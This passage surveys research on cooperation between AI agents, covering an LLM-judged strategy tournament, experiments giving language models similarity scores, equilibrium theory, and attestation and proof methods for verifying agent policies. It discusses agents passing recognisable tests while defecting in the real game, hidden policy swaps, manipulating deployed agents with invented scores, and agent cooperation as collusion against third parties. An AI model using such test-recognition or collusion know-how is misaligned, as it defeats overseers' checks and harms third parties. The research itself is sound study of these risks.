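Glass simulated a population in which the share of strategy *i* settles at a level proportional to exp(β*R*ᵢ), where *R*ᵢ is its average payoff against that population and β sets how strongly payoffs affect the shares. At β = 20, the population has two stable end points. In one, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each make up a third of the population and Generous has almost disappeared. In the other, Chivalry protects Generous, which makes up 17%, and Cooperation coalition has almost disappeared. Of 2,000 random starting populations, 80% reached the first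 end point and 20% reached the second.

Chivalry can keep Cooperation coalition out once the second population is established. A newcomer using the coalition's rule would save 2.71 by taking from four of the five main strategies there, but lose 3.43 because Chivalry would refuse to share with it. This works only when there are at least about 26 units to divide. With fewer, only the first outcome is stable.

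Total payoffs in the two populations differ by just 0.3%, so which side wins makes little difference to the total. Unconditional generosity did badly even as a way of helping others. When Glass assigned one strategy to a block of authors who cared only about total payoffs and let the other authors adapt, Generous ranked eighth of nine, because it encouraged exploitation.

### The judge's influence

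When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each shares if and only if the other would, so they could both share or both take. FairBot's rule is similarly circular, but Löb's theorem guarantees that it cooperates with its copy, and εGroundedFairBot avoids the circularity by sometimes cooperating without checking what its opponent would do. Mirror's text doesn't determine whether the copies share or take, so the language model has to choose.

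In one published decision, with Mirror as dictator and Universalizability as recipient, the judge had to decide whether a population of Mirrors would share with each other. It identified the question as circular, compared Mirror to tit-for-tat, and concluded that they would. Glass argues that the author of such a strategy most likely meant this, but accepts that logic alone doesn't require it. Some of the cooperation in the tournament therefore depends on how the judge interpreted the strategies, and a more literal or suspicious judge could have applied the same words and chosen to take.

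A strategy also loses a lot when it is misread. If a dictator wrongly takes from it, it loses 3.43, whereas a dictator who wrongly shares loses only 0.68. Anti-exploiter and Universalizability made the same nine decisions as Mirror but tied for fifth place, only because the judge decided that they were too generous for Cooperation coalition to share with. This decision is defensible, because they would share with the coalition even if it stopped sharing with them, whereas Mirror would not. The judges Glass tried did not all agree on it.

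Glass repeated all 81 decisions with two other models to see how much the choice of judge mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. The disagreements involved five borderline cases, such as whether Chivalry and Conditional cooperator should accept each other. A safety filter wrongly flagged eight of Fable's decisions involving Chivalry's document as cybersecurity risks and blocked them, so Claude Opus 4.8 made those instead.

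Agreement this high suggests that short, sincere strategies leave little room for interpretation, though 18 of the 81 decisions were trivial because the dictator was Generous or Selfish. Documents written to manipulate the judge would be a harder test, but the tournament's rules forbid secret signals between allied strategies, and its organiser reviews submissions by hand and rejects obvious attempts to give the judge instructions. The agreement figures are therefore little evidence of how a judge would handle an author trying to deceive it.

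## Language models told how alike they are

Many AI agents run on the same few language models, so two agents that meet may reason in almost the same way even though they work for different users. A designer could give them a score for how similarly they reason instead of showing them each other's strategies. Kundu and colleagues tested how nine language models respond to such a score. Unlike the reading in a difference game, the score stayed the same whatever the model decided.

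Each model received the rules of a one-shot game, an instruction to maximise its own points, and a score for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, such as 80%. It was also told that the other agent saw the same score and was trying to maximise its own points. The model reasoned in writing, then gave a probability for each action. Scores ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten samples of each decision.

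The first of several wordings stated only that the model was X% similar to its opponent. Some models took this to mean that the two had similar values or style, and others that there was an X% chance their answers were correlated. The final wording specified how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem.

### How the models responded

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

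When given a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B switched abruptly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 changed over several steps. The sixth model was Qwen 3.5 27B.

Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to 0% as the score rose further. With ten samples, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, far too small to explain the fall.

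Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons in the transcripts. Self-interest was prominent at every score, and concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Reasoning from the players' symmetry became steadily more common as the score rose, reaching 96% in some cases. The models therefore seem to have cooperated because they expected to earn more, not out of kindness towards similar models.

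### Two ways to reason about a copy

An evidential decision theorist judges an action by the outcome an agent should expect on learning that it will take that action. Suppose two exact copies of a model receive the same prompt and choose without randomness. They will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 2, and mutual defection, worth 1. Each copy knows it can't earn 3 by defecting while the other cooperates. The argument assumes that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, even if neither choice causes the other. Kundu and colleagues think this reasoning suits AI agents better than people, because two AI agents may use the same module to make their decisions.

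A causal decision theorist judges an action by what it brings about. An agent can't change what the other agent chooses, and defecting earns 1 more whatever that choice is. One of the study's test questions shows the appeal of this view. In it, scientists find a gene that causes both heart attacks and waking up late. Waking up late is then evidence of a coming heart attack, but setting an alarm won't prevent one. On the causal view, an agent that cooperates so that its copy will cooperate makes the same mistake as someone who sets an alarm to prevent a heart attack. Two causal reasoners get 1 each, but either would have got 0 by cooperating, because its opponent defected.

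Functional decision theory offers a different reason to cooperate. It holds that exact copies carry out the same computation, so an agent that decides what the computation outputs decides both copies' actions. This reasoning does not apply to genes, because an agent's decisions cannot change them.

The transcripts contain both evidential and causal reasoning, sometimes from the same model at the same score. At 60%, for example, Gemma cooperated in one transcript, reasoning that if it cooperated, the other agent would be more likely to cooperate too. In another it defected, reasoning that a similar agent would also see that defection was dominant. GPT 5.4 mini gave the second argument even at 100%.

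The causal argument may also explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating at the highest scores. A causal reasoner that learns it faces a near-copy becomes more confident that the other agent will defect. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues cite, more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory, so later models may respond differently.

### Similarity equilibrium

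Kundu and colleagues turn the evidential calculation into a new kind of equilibrium. Suppose both players use strategy *s*, and one considers switching to *s*′. In a Nash equilibrium, the player assumes that the other will keep using *s*. In a similarity equilibrium, it assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability *b* and keep *s* otherwise. The strategy is in equilibrium if no switch looks profitable on that assumption:

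*u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*s*′, *bs*′ + (1 − *b*)*s*) for every *s*′

At *b* = 0, this is the ordinary Nash condition. At *b* = 1, the players must use whichever shared strategy has the highest payoff. For values in between, every symmetric two-player game with two actions has a similarity equilibrium, but some games with three or more actions have none.

Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose both players always cooperate. If one considers defecting with probability *d*, it expects the other to defect with probability *bd*. Its expected payoff is

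3 + (2 − 3*b*)*d* − *bd*²

This is the same formula as for a program that defects against εGroundedFairBot, with *b* in place of 1 − ε, so the same bounds apply. Full cooperation is stable against constant defection (a pure deviation) when *b* is at least 1/2, but against occasional defection (a mixed deviation) only when *b* is at least 2/3.

εGroundedFairBot's response is real, because it simulates the other program. Here, *b* is only a belief about how two decisions are correlated, and a causal decision theorist would not use it in this way.

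Mutual defection is an equilibrium only up to *b* = 1/4. For *b* between 1/4 and 2/3, the players cooperate with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals two-thirds at *b* = 1/2. Gradient learners with coupled parameters also stopped at two-thirds when the coupling was 0.5.

### Predicted and observed switch points

The experiment's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 make the prediction simpler. A player that defects with probability *d* expects a payoff of 2 + (1 − 2*b*)*d*. There is no *d*² term, so occasional and constant defection both stop raising this payoff at *b* = 1/2. If a model uses the score as *b*, it should defect when the score is below 50%, be indifferent at 50% and cooperate above 50%.

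Since the scores rose in steps of ten, a model that followed this rule would cooperate fully from 60%. The six models that switched did so at that score or up to two steps later. Kimi K2.6 correctly calculated the tie at 50%, but cooperated in one transcript and defected in another. Kundu and colleagues also varied how much Gemini 3 Flash reasoned. At the highest setting, it switched sharply at 50%, as the theory predicts.

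Some late switches may come from a different reading of the score. Most models took 80% to mean that the other agent had an 80% chance of matching their choice and would otherwise follow its own rational strategy, which they assumed was defection. A few assumed that it would otherwise take the opposite action. Claude Haiku 4.5 must have done this in one transcript at 80%, because it valued cooperation at 1.6 and defection at 1.4, which is correct only if the other agent cooperates with a defector 20% of the time.

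The table shows the score above which cooperating pays more than defecting under each assumption.

| If the other agent doesn't match, it | Payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| defects | 50% | 33% |
| cooperates | 50% | 50% |
| takes the opposite action | 75% | 71% |

A model that made the opposite-action assumption would start cooperating at a score of 80%. Under that assumption, a score of 50% would not be evidence of similarity, because two coin tosses also match half the time.

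The models also responded to changes in the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 10, leaving the gain from defecting at 1, the predicted threshold fell to 20% and then 10%. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B cooperated at lower scores too, reaching almost full cooperation between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 should have no effect, and it made no qualitative difference. This is good evidence that these models were calculating expected payoffs and not just reacting to the word "similar".

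### Other games

The theory was less successful in a three-player public goods game. Each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. A contributor gets back half of its own unit and half a unit for each other player who contributes. If both others follow its choice with probability *b*, contributing changes its payoff by −0.5 + *b*, so the threshold is again 50%. But DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped contributing. Only Gemini 3 Flash contributed at high rates once *b* reached 60%.

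Kundu and colleagues suggest that when a player faces two others, each with a score of 50%, the chance that both will also contribute is only 25%. The models may see the game this way, but it is not a good reason to withhold a contribution. Each extra contributor is still worth half a unit, so the payoff depends on the average number of contributors, not on the chance that everyone contributes.

In the Stag Hunt, models often hunted the stag without being given a score, and low scores made them do so less often. In chicken, where swerving is the cooperative action, almost any score led most models to swerve every time, but Gemma never swerved at 0%. The models' stated reason was that a completely different driver would not make the same choice, so going straight was safe. This again assumes that a different agent will take the opposite action.

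The fifth game was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5 and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. Gemini 3 Flash again chose the cooperative price at high similarity scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro did too, but it mostly defected at 100%. Gemma cooperated only at 100%, where it did so about 60% of the time.

### What the score is based on

A real similarity score has to come from comparing the two agents in some way. Kundu and colleagues repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment and told the models which test had supposedly produced the score. Seven were published benchmarks, including expert-level exam questions, moral dilemmas and a questionnaire about career interests. The researchers designed the other three. One compared how the agents respond to similarity scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is as relevant as a test could be. The other two compared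 random coin tosses and die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent, so the results contained no information about the agents.

The choice of test made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when the score came from coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Naming a test also made Claude's cooperation rise steadily with the score instead of collapsing near 100%.

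The prompt may be partly responsible. It asked the models to think hard about how important the test was, but it also stated as fact that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs. A model that cooperated after a coin-toss score may have believed this statement without treating the coin tosses as evidence.

The researchers then calculated real scores for five models, using 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. In one method, the score was usually the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. In the other, a model read another's answers and explanations and judged how similar the two were. It did not see its own answers or know that the score would affect a later game.

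Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was answer agreement on the exam questions, where the models often disagreed, though their own judgements were still high. When models saw another model's answers without the explanations, they gave consistently lower scores, so the style of reasoning seems to have influenced their scores more than the conclusions did.

Models can also agree often because the questions are easy. One question in the moral benchmark asks whether a surgeon should follow procedures to save the patient or make a critical mistake. Any two competent models will agree on that, and their agreement is almost no help in predicting whether either will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

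### Trust or suggestibility

The case for calling this trust is that most of the models cooperated selectively. They defected at low scores, changed their threshold for cooperating when the payoffs changed, and justified cooperation by their own expected gain. An evidential reasoner should behave roughly this way if the score really is the probability that the other agent will make the same choice.

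But several results are hard to explain as reasoning about evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned only that a score existed and was unavailable. Calling agents 30% different is equivalent to calling them 70% similar, but when the prompt used the word "different", Gemma 4 31B cooperated only at a difference of 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. People can be similarly suggestible. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

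A high similarity score can also be misleading about the game, even if it accurately measures agreement on the test. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 mini both learn that they are 90% similar because they agree on most moral dilemmas. Judging by the first experiment, Gemini will cooperate and GPT will defect, which gives Gemini 0 and GPT 3. Gemini's calculation assumes that if it cooperates, GPT will too, but GPT defects at every similarity score.

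The principals face the original dilemma if they can change their models without changing the score. A principal that replaces its model with a defector keeps the other side's cooperation and earns 3 instead of 2. In the terms used earlier, *q* and *r* are equal. The models often calculate correctly, but they check the score too little for their cooperation to count as trust. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use invented scores to manipulate deployed agents.

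### Comparison with contracts, mediators and repetition

The researchers also let the models play each other with the real scores and compared the results with *CoopEval*'s results for other mechanisms. Two of these mechanisms change the game so that even a causal reasoner has a reason to cooperate.

Contracts let players agree to payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to pay the cooperator 1.5, both players end up with 1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Mediation lets players delegate their move to a third party. A suitable mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone, so a player who delegates can't be exploited. The language models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

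Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, they changed partners and saw records of past play.

Kundu and colleagues rank their scores based on moral dilemmas and personality tests second, just above mediation, because using them led to about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 69.5% for mediation. However, the 72% comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, while the 69.5% appears to be the average over all four dilemmas in *CoopEval*. The next table uses only the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation.

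| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Contracts | 1.84 |
| Mediation | 1.83 |
| Similarity judged from explanations on a personality test | 1.80 |
| Repetition | 1.77 |
| Similarity measured by agreement on moral dilemmas | 1.73 |
| Reputation, two versions | 1.41 and 1.36 |
| No mechanism | 1.10 |
| Similarity measured by agreement on exam questions | 1.02 |

In this comparison, agreement on moral dilemmas ranks below both repetition and mediation. The two studies used different sets of models, so small gaps in the table mean little. For example, the result without a mechanism includes GPT-4o, which sometimes cooperated anyway. The wide spread among the similarity scores is more informative, because it shows that a designer could get nearly full cooperation or almost none from the same models by choosing a different test. Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*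 that the other results also depend on how the researchers implemented each mechanism. Reputation, for instance, might work better if agents could agree on how to interpret each other's records.

*CoopEval* also simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common, and contracts, mediation and repetition each led to almost full cooperation. Similarity scores would have trouble sustaining cooperation in such a population if they stayed high for a model like GPT 5.4 mini, because it would earn 3 from every partner that trusted the score and so become more common.

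### Shared identity and past behaviour

A model might cooperate with a copy because it favours its own kind or because it expects the copy to reach the same decision. Za, Panos and Čuhel separated these explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and over 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when the other's decisions were correlated with theirs. They were therefore responding to shared reasoning rather than shared identity, which fits the self-interested arguments in the transcripts Kundu and colleagues collected.

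Za and colleagues also found that models differed in ways that would make a general similarity score unreliable. The same instruction to be rational pushed different model families in opposite directions. But after 5 to 10 test scenarios, their method explained about half the variation in how a model behaved in new ones. A short test of strategic decisions may therefore predict a partner's behaviour better than hundreds of questions about careers or surgery.

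The agents in the 2026 study by Meulemans and colleagues had this kind of evidence, and inferred similarity from behaviour. According to Kundu and colleagues, some of these agents saw the full history of their play with their partner, while others saw how their partner had played against the same computer-controlled characters they had faced themselves. The second version is a better test of similarity because the two agents had not dealt with each other before, so they had no past behaviour to reward or punish.

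Meulemans and colleagues explain the cooperation that followed with what they call an embedded equilibrium. An agent starts out uncertain about how it makes decisions. As it plans, it learns what it is inclined to do and treats that as evidence about what similar partners will do. In their 2025 paper on the theory, they point out that this lets an agent predict a partner in a situation where it has never seen the partner act.

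A record of play is harder to misread than a similarity percentage. An agent that always defects can be told apart from a conditional cooperator once the record includes a situation where they choose differently. An agent reading the record can also judge whether the evidence is relevant, which it can't do with a percentage alone. However, a partner that knows how others will use its record can imitate them until the decision that matters and then defect.

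## How the cases differ in what is seen and who vouches for it

The table lists the main cases, roughly in order of how much an agent sees of the other's policy.

| Case | What an agent sees | Who learns | Base game | Did cooperation arise? | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The other program's text | Nobody | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes, between exact copies | Identical text |
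| FairBot, DupocBot | The other program's text | Nobody | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Proofs that fit within the search limit |
| Tournament of 2013 | The other program's text | Nobody | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Far from fully | Whether strangers could use the code |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's language models | The other program's text | The models, between matches | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin Game | Partly | The goals in the prompt, and probably repetition |
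| Glass's tournament | A short prose strategy | Nobody | Dictator game, in both roles | Yes, between most conditional strategies | How a language model read the prose |
| LOLA | Parameters and payoffs | Both agents | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Mostly | Anticipating the other's next learning step |
| Todorov and colleagues' learners | One parameter | Both agents | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes, with strong coupling | Coupling that was there from the start |
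| εGroundedFairBot | A simulated move | Nobody | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | Simulations that the other can't recognise |
| Hutter's learners | The other's chance of cooperating | Both agents | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Only with LOLA or SOS | How far ahead the learners looked |
| Difference games | A noisy measure of difference | Both networks, in turn | High-Dimensional Prisoner's Dilemma | Partly | Pretraining |
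| Kundu and colleagues' language models | A fixed similarity score | Nobody | One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | In six of nine models, at high scores | Taking the score at face value |
| DUOS | Past moves only | Both agents | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes, between copies | Training that included self-play |

More access does not always lead to more cooperation. The 2013 entrants could read all of each other's code but fell far short of full cooperation, while six language models cooperated after seeing a single percentage. Access can give a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate only if a change in its behaviour also changes what the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues formalised this condition as a theorem.

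### Changes that leave no trace

In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. Both principals choose from the same known list of programs, and a rule called a transparency map determines what belief the opponent receives about each program on the list. Each side has its own map, so one may see more than the other. Duclaux and colleagues treat the maps as something a designer controls, as the operator of an agent platform might.

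A player has undetectable deviations if it can play any action it wants by switching to a program that gives the opponent exactly the same belief. This must hold for every program it might have submitted and every belief that program might receive. Leaving randomisation aside, if both players have undetectable deviations, only the Nash equilibria of the base game remain, as the first section explained.

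1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and play the actions *a*₁ and *a*₂.
2. Let *x* be player 1's best reply to *a*₂. Some program plays *x* here and looks the same to player 2 as the one player 1 submitted.
3. If player 1 switches to that program, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still plays *a*₂. Player 1 now earns the payoff of *x* against *a*₂.
4. The original programs were in equilibrium, so the switch gains nothing, and *a*₁ must already have been a best reply to *a*₂.
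5. The same argument for player 2 shows that *a*₂ is a best reply to *a*₁, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Conversely, constant programs that play a Nash equilibrium of the base game are in equilibrium under any maps, as they are with full access.

The first four steps use only player 1's ability to deviate undetected, which is enough to rule out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is always the best reply, so player 1 defects in every such equilibrium. Player 2 then defects too, because submitting DefectBot instead of cooperating raises its payoff from 0 to 1. Therefore, even if one player's policy is fully visible, the players can't sustain cooperation when the other can hide any change to its own policy.

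With black-box tests, an owner can swap in an agent that gives the same test answers and defects everywhere else. The number of tests therefore matters much less than whether the agent can recognise them. Suppose a tester runs a single test that looks exactly like the real game, and cooperates only if the agent cooperated in the test. With the usual payoffs, an agent that defects with probability *d* earns 3 − *d* − *d*² on average, so it does best by never defecting. If the tester relies on a thousand recognisable tests, the agent can pass them all, defect in the real game and earn 5.

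### How much transparency cooperation needs

To study the cases between full access and none, Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with the eight programs from their population simulation and the same payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They adapted each program to act on a belief. The adapted program adds up the probabilities that the belief assigns to the programs on the list that the original would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution.

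The beliefs are blurred versions of the opponent's submitted program. Each program on the list gets a probability proportional to exp(−*D*/*T*), where *D* is its distance from the submitted program and *T* sets the amount of blurring. Duclaux and colleagues measured distance in two ways. The behavioural distance is the number of opponents on the list against which two programs act differently. The code distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

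For example, at *T* = 1 with the behavioural distance, a program facing DupocBot assigns a probability of 67% to its opponent being DupocBot. Three programs whose actions differ from DupocBot's against two opponents get 9% each, and the other four share the rest. DupocBot would cooperate with three of the eight programs, including itself, which together have a probability of 77%. It therefore cooperates with its own copy at a caution of 0.7 but defects at 0.8.

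The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so at a level of 0.5 the signal provides an average of 1.5 bits. The researchers worked out the equilibria at 101 levels from 0 to 1 and, at each level, simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs spread. The table shows the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

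| Caution | Behavioural distance | Code distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling among four programs and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, including full transparency.

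In these experiments, any switch among the eight programs was detectable once transparency was above zero, because each program produced a different belief. Cooperation still failed below the threshold. A program with a caution of 0.8 treats totals of 50% and 70% alike, so a deviation that moves the total only within that range carries no penalty. Cooperation therefore requires both that deviations be detectable and that the signal be strong enough to change the opponent's action.

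The exact thresholds depend on these eight programs and on the earlier assumption that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always allows at least as much cooperation. They treat cooperation in these experiments as a model of collusion, because the same access can help agents cooperate against the interests of a third party.

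### Cases that look alike

The theorem explains why a similarity score can support cooperation in a difference game but not when it comes from unrelated questions. In a difference game, if a principal makes its policy less cooperative, the other side's reading of the difference rises. A score based on moral dilemmas or career interests stays the same if a principal retrains its model only to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Principals therefore cannot sustain cooperation in equilibrium on the basis of such a score, and careful agents should ignore it. Kundu and colleagues accept the general point, writing that a score warrants cooperation only if it is evidence about the other agent's strategic behaviour, and may otherwise work "merely as a persuasive label".

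This argument concerns principals who can choose or alter their agents. Two unaltered copies of one model may still have an evidential reason to cooperate because they are copies, but their answers about careers can't establish that.

A more relevant test makes deception harder but still possible. If the score came from decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would change once a model began defecting in the test, but not if the model defected only in the real game. An agent can use the same loophole if it can recognise that another agent is simulating it. When a language model has read only its opponent's previous program, the opponent can use the loophole for one match at a time. Tag-based cooperation is the extreme case, because an agent with any policy can carry any label, so no deviation can be detected.

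Hidden changes did not cause the other failures in the first table. Hutter's naive learners predicted each other exactly, so a learner could not hide that it was cooperating less. They defected because they never learned to use the predictions enough. The 2013 entrants' programs received every change in an opponent's code but often couldn't interpret it.

### Showing one policy and running another

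In program games and Glass's tournament, the text that the other side reads is the policy that runs. Elsewhere, a principal could show one program and run another, and its opponent could not detect the deviation even after reading every line. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, count changes made after inspection among the problems for program equilibrium.

One hardware solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer where a program can run without the machine's owner reading or altering it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* how such an environment can use remote attestation to prove which program ran.

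1. When the program loads, the environment records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. After the program produces an output, the environment signs a document containing this fingerprint and a hash of the input and output.
3. The other side checks the signature with a key that the chip maker or cloud company publishes.
4. It also computes the expected fingerprint from the public source code and checks that the two match.

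A valid signed document guarantees that a specific program produced a specific output from a specific input. Jin and colleagues tested the procedure by altering the program in ten trials, the signed document in a hundred, and the output in another hundred. The check caught every change. Running agents this way added about 34% to their response times, and each document took another tenth of a second. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one.

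The guarantee is only as reliable as the hardware and the company behind it. Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have extracted secrets from these environments by observing timing and memory use.

Attestation also covers only what the environment measured. Jin and colleagues wanted to keep the developer's agent secret while proving that a safety filter had run, so their public program loads the agent after the measurement. That is reasonable for a safety filter, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a principal could write "defect" into the secret prompt without changing the fingerprint.

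Their agents also called a language model run by another company. The attested code shows which service the agent called, but not which weights that service used. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software test that reliably reveals when a determined provider has substituted another model, and describes trusted hardware as the most robust remedy.

Omega, a system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), measures much more of the agent. Its reports cover the agent's code, its rules, the language model, any add-ons that modify the model, and the user's input. Each report also includes a random number from the user, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains that agents can put the resulting fingerprint in their messages and check each other before they work together. The check has to run in both directions,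 because one agent that could hide a change is enough to prevent cooperation. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a protocol that lets environments on Intel and AMD chips verify each other.

### Proving something about a secret policy

A fingerprint of a program's code means little to someone who has never seen the code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a company with secret code can attest that some program ran, but not that the program deserves trust. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact about a secret without revealing it, could show that a secret program is safe, but not that the agent one is dealing with runs that program. The survey proposes tying an audit of the code to the code's attested fingerprint. In principle, an auditor could use this method to certify that a secret program cooperates with every holder of the same certificate and defects against everyone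 else.

Cryptographic proofs can also replace trust in the hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a prototype for companies that sell access to secret models. The company publishes a commitment that fixes the model's weights, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words without revealing them. For each response, it then proves that it holds a record of a computation that fits the commitment and produced that response.

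The proof checks only a random sample of the computation, so some cheating can pass. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the generated tokens, in every response and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model. They are far too loose for a Prisoner's Dilemma, where changing one word turns cooperation into defection. Lowering both limits to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work and still allows one false word in a response longer than about ten words. The commitment also shows only that the hidden prompt is unchanged, not what instructions it contains.

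Such proofs are also slow. Song's prototype took 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an earlier system to prove a complete run of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it reveals only the values, including weights, along a path through the network.

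### Binding the action instead

Principals can avoid the problem by committing to actions or payments, so nobody has to see a policy. The mediators and contracts in *CoopEval* work this way. A mediator's plan is public and each player's decision to delegate is visible to it, so a player can't secretly opt out. Contract payments depend on what the players do. *CoopEval* cites earlier theoretical work showing that unilateral promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its contracts take effect only if the players accept them. Across its four social dilemmas, contracts achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% without any mechanism.

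In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate contracts in a board game. Players pay for each move with a coloured chip, and on many boards at least one player needs chips that the other holds. Without a contract, a player could promise to pay for its partner's later moves and then break the promise.

With a coded contract, a judge model turned the agreement into a short structured file, both players approved it, and the game carried out each transfer automatically. The contract guaranteed only the listed transfers, and a player who no longer had a promised chip scored zero. With a prose contract, the judge reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether it covered the proposed move, so enforcement also depended on the judge's interpretation. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve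 cooperation beyond ordinary trading.

A contract also avoids the risk that an inspector will learn something it can exploit, such as the password in Kovařík and colleagues' example. Schlegel and Sun suggest using trusted hardware to make forgetting credible. A seller could then let a buyer's agent examine valuable information, knowing that the hardware will delete it if they don't agree on a price. An agent could inspect another's policy in the same way and keep only a verdict on whether the other will cooperate.
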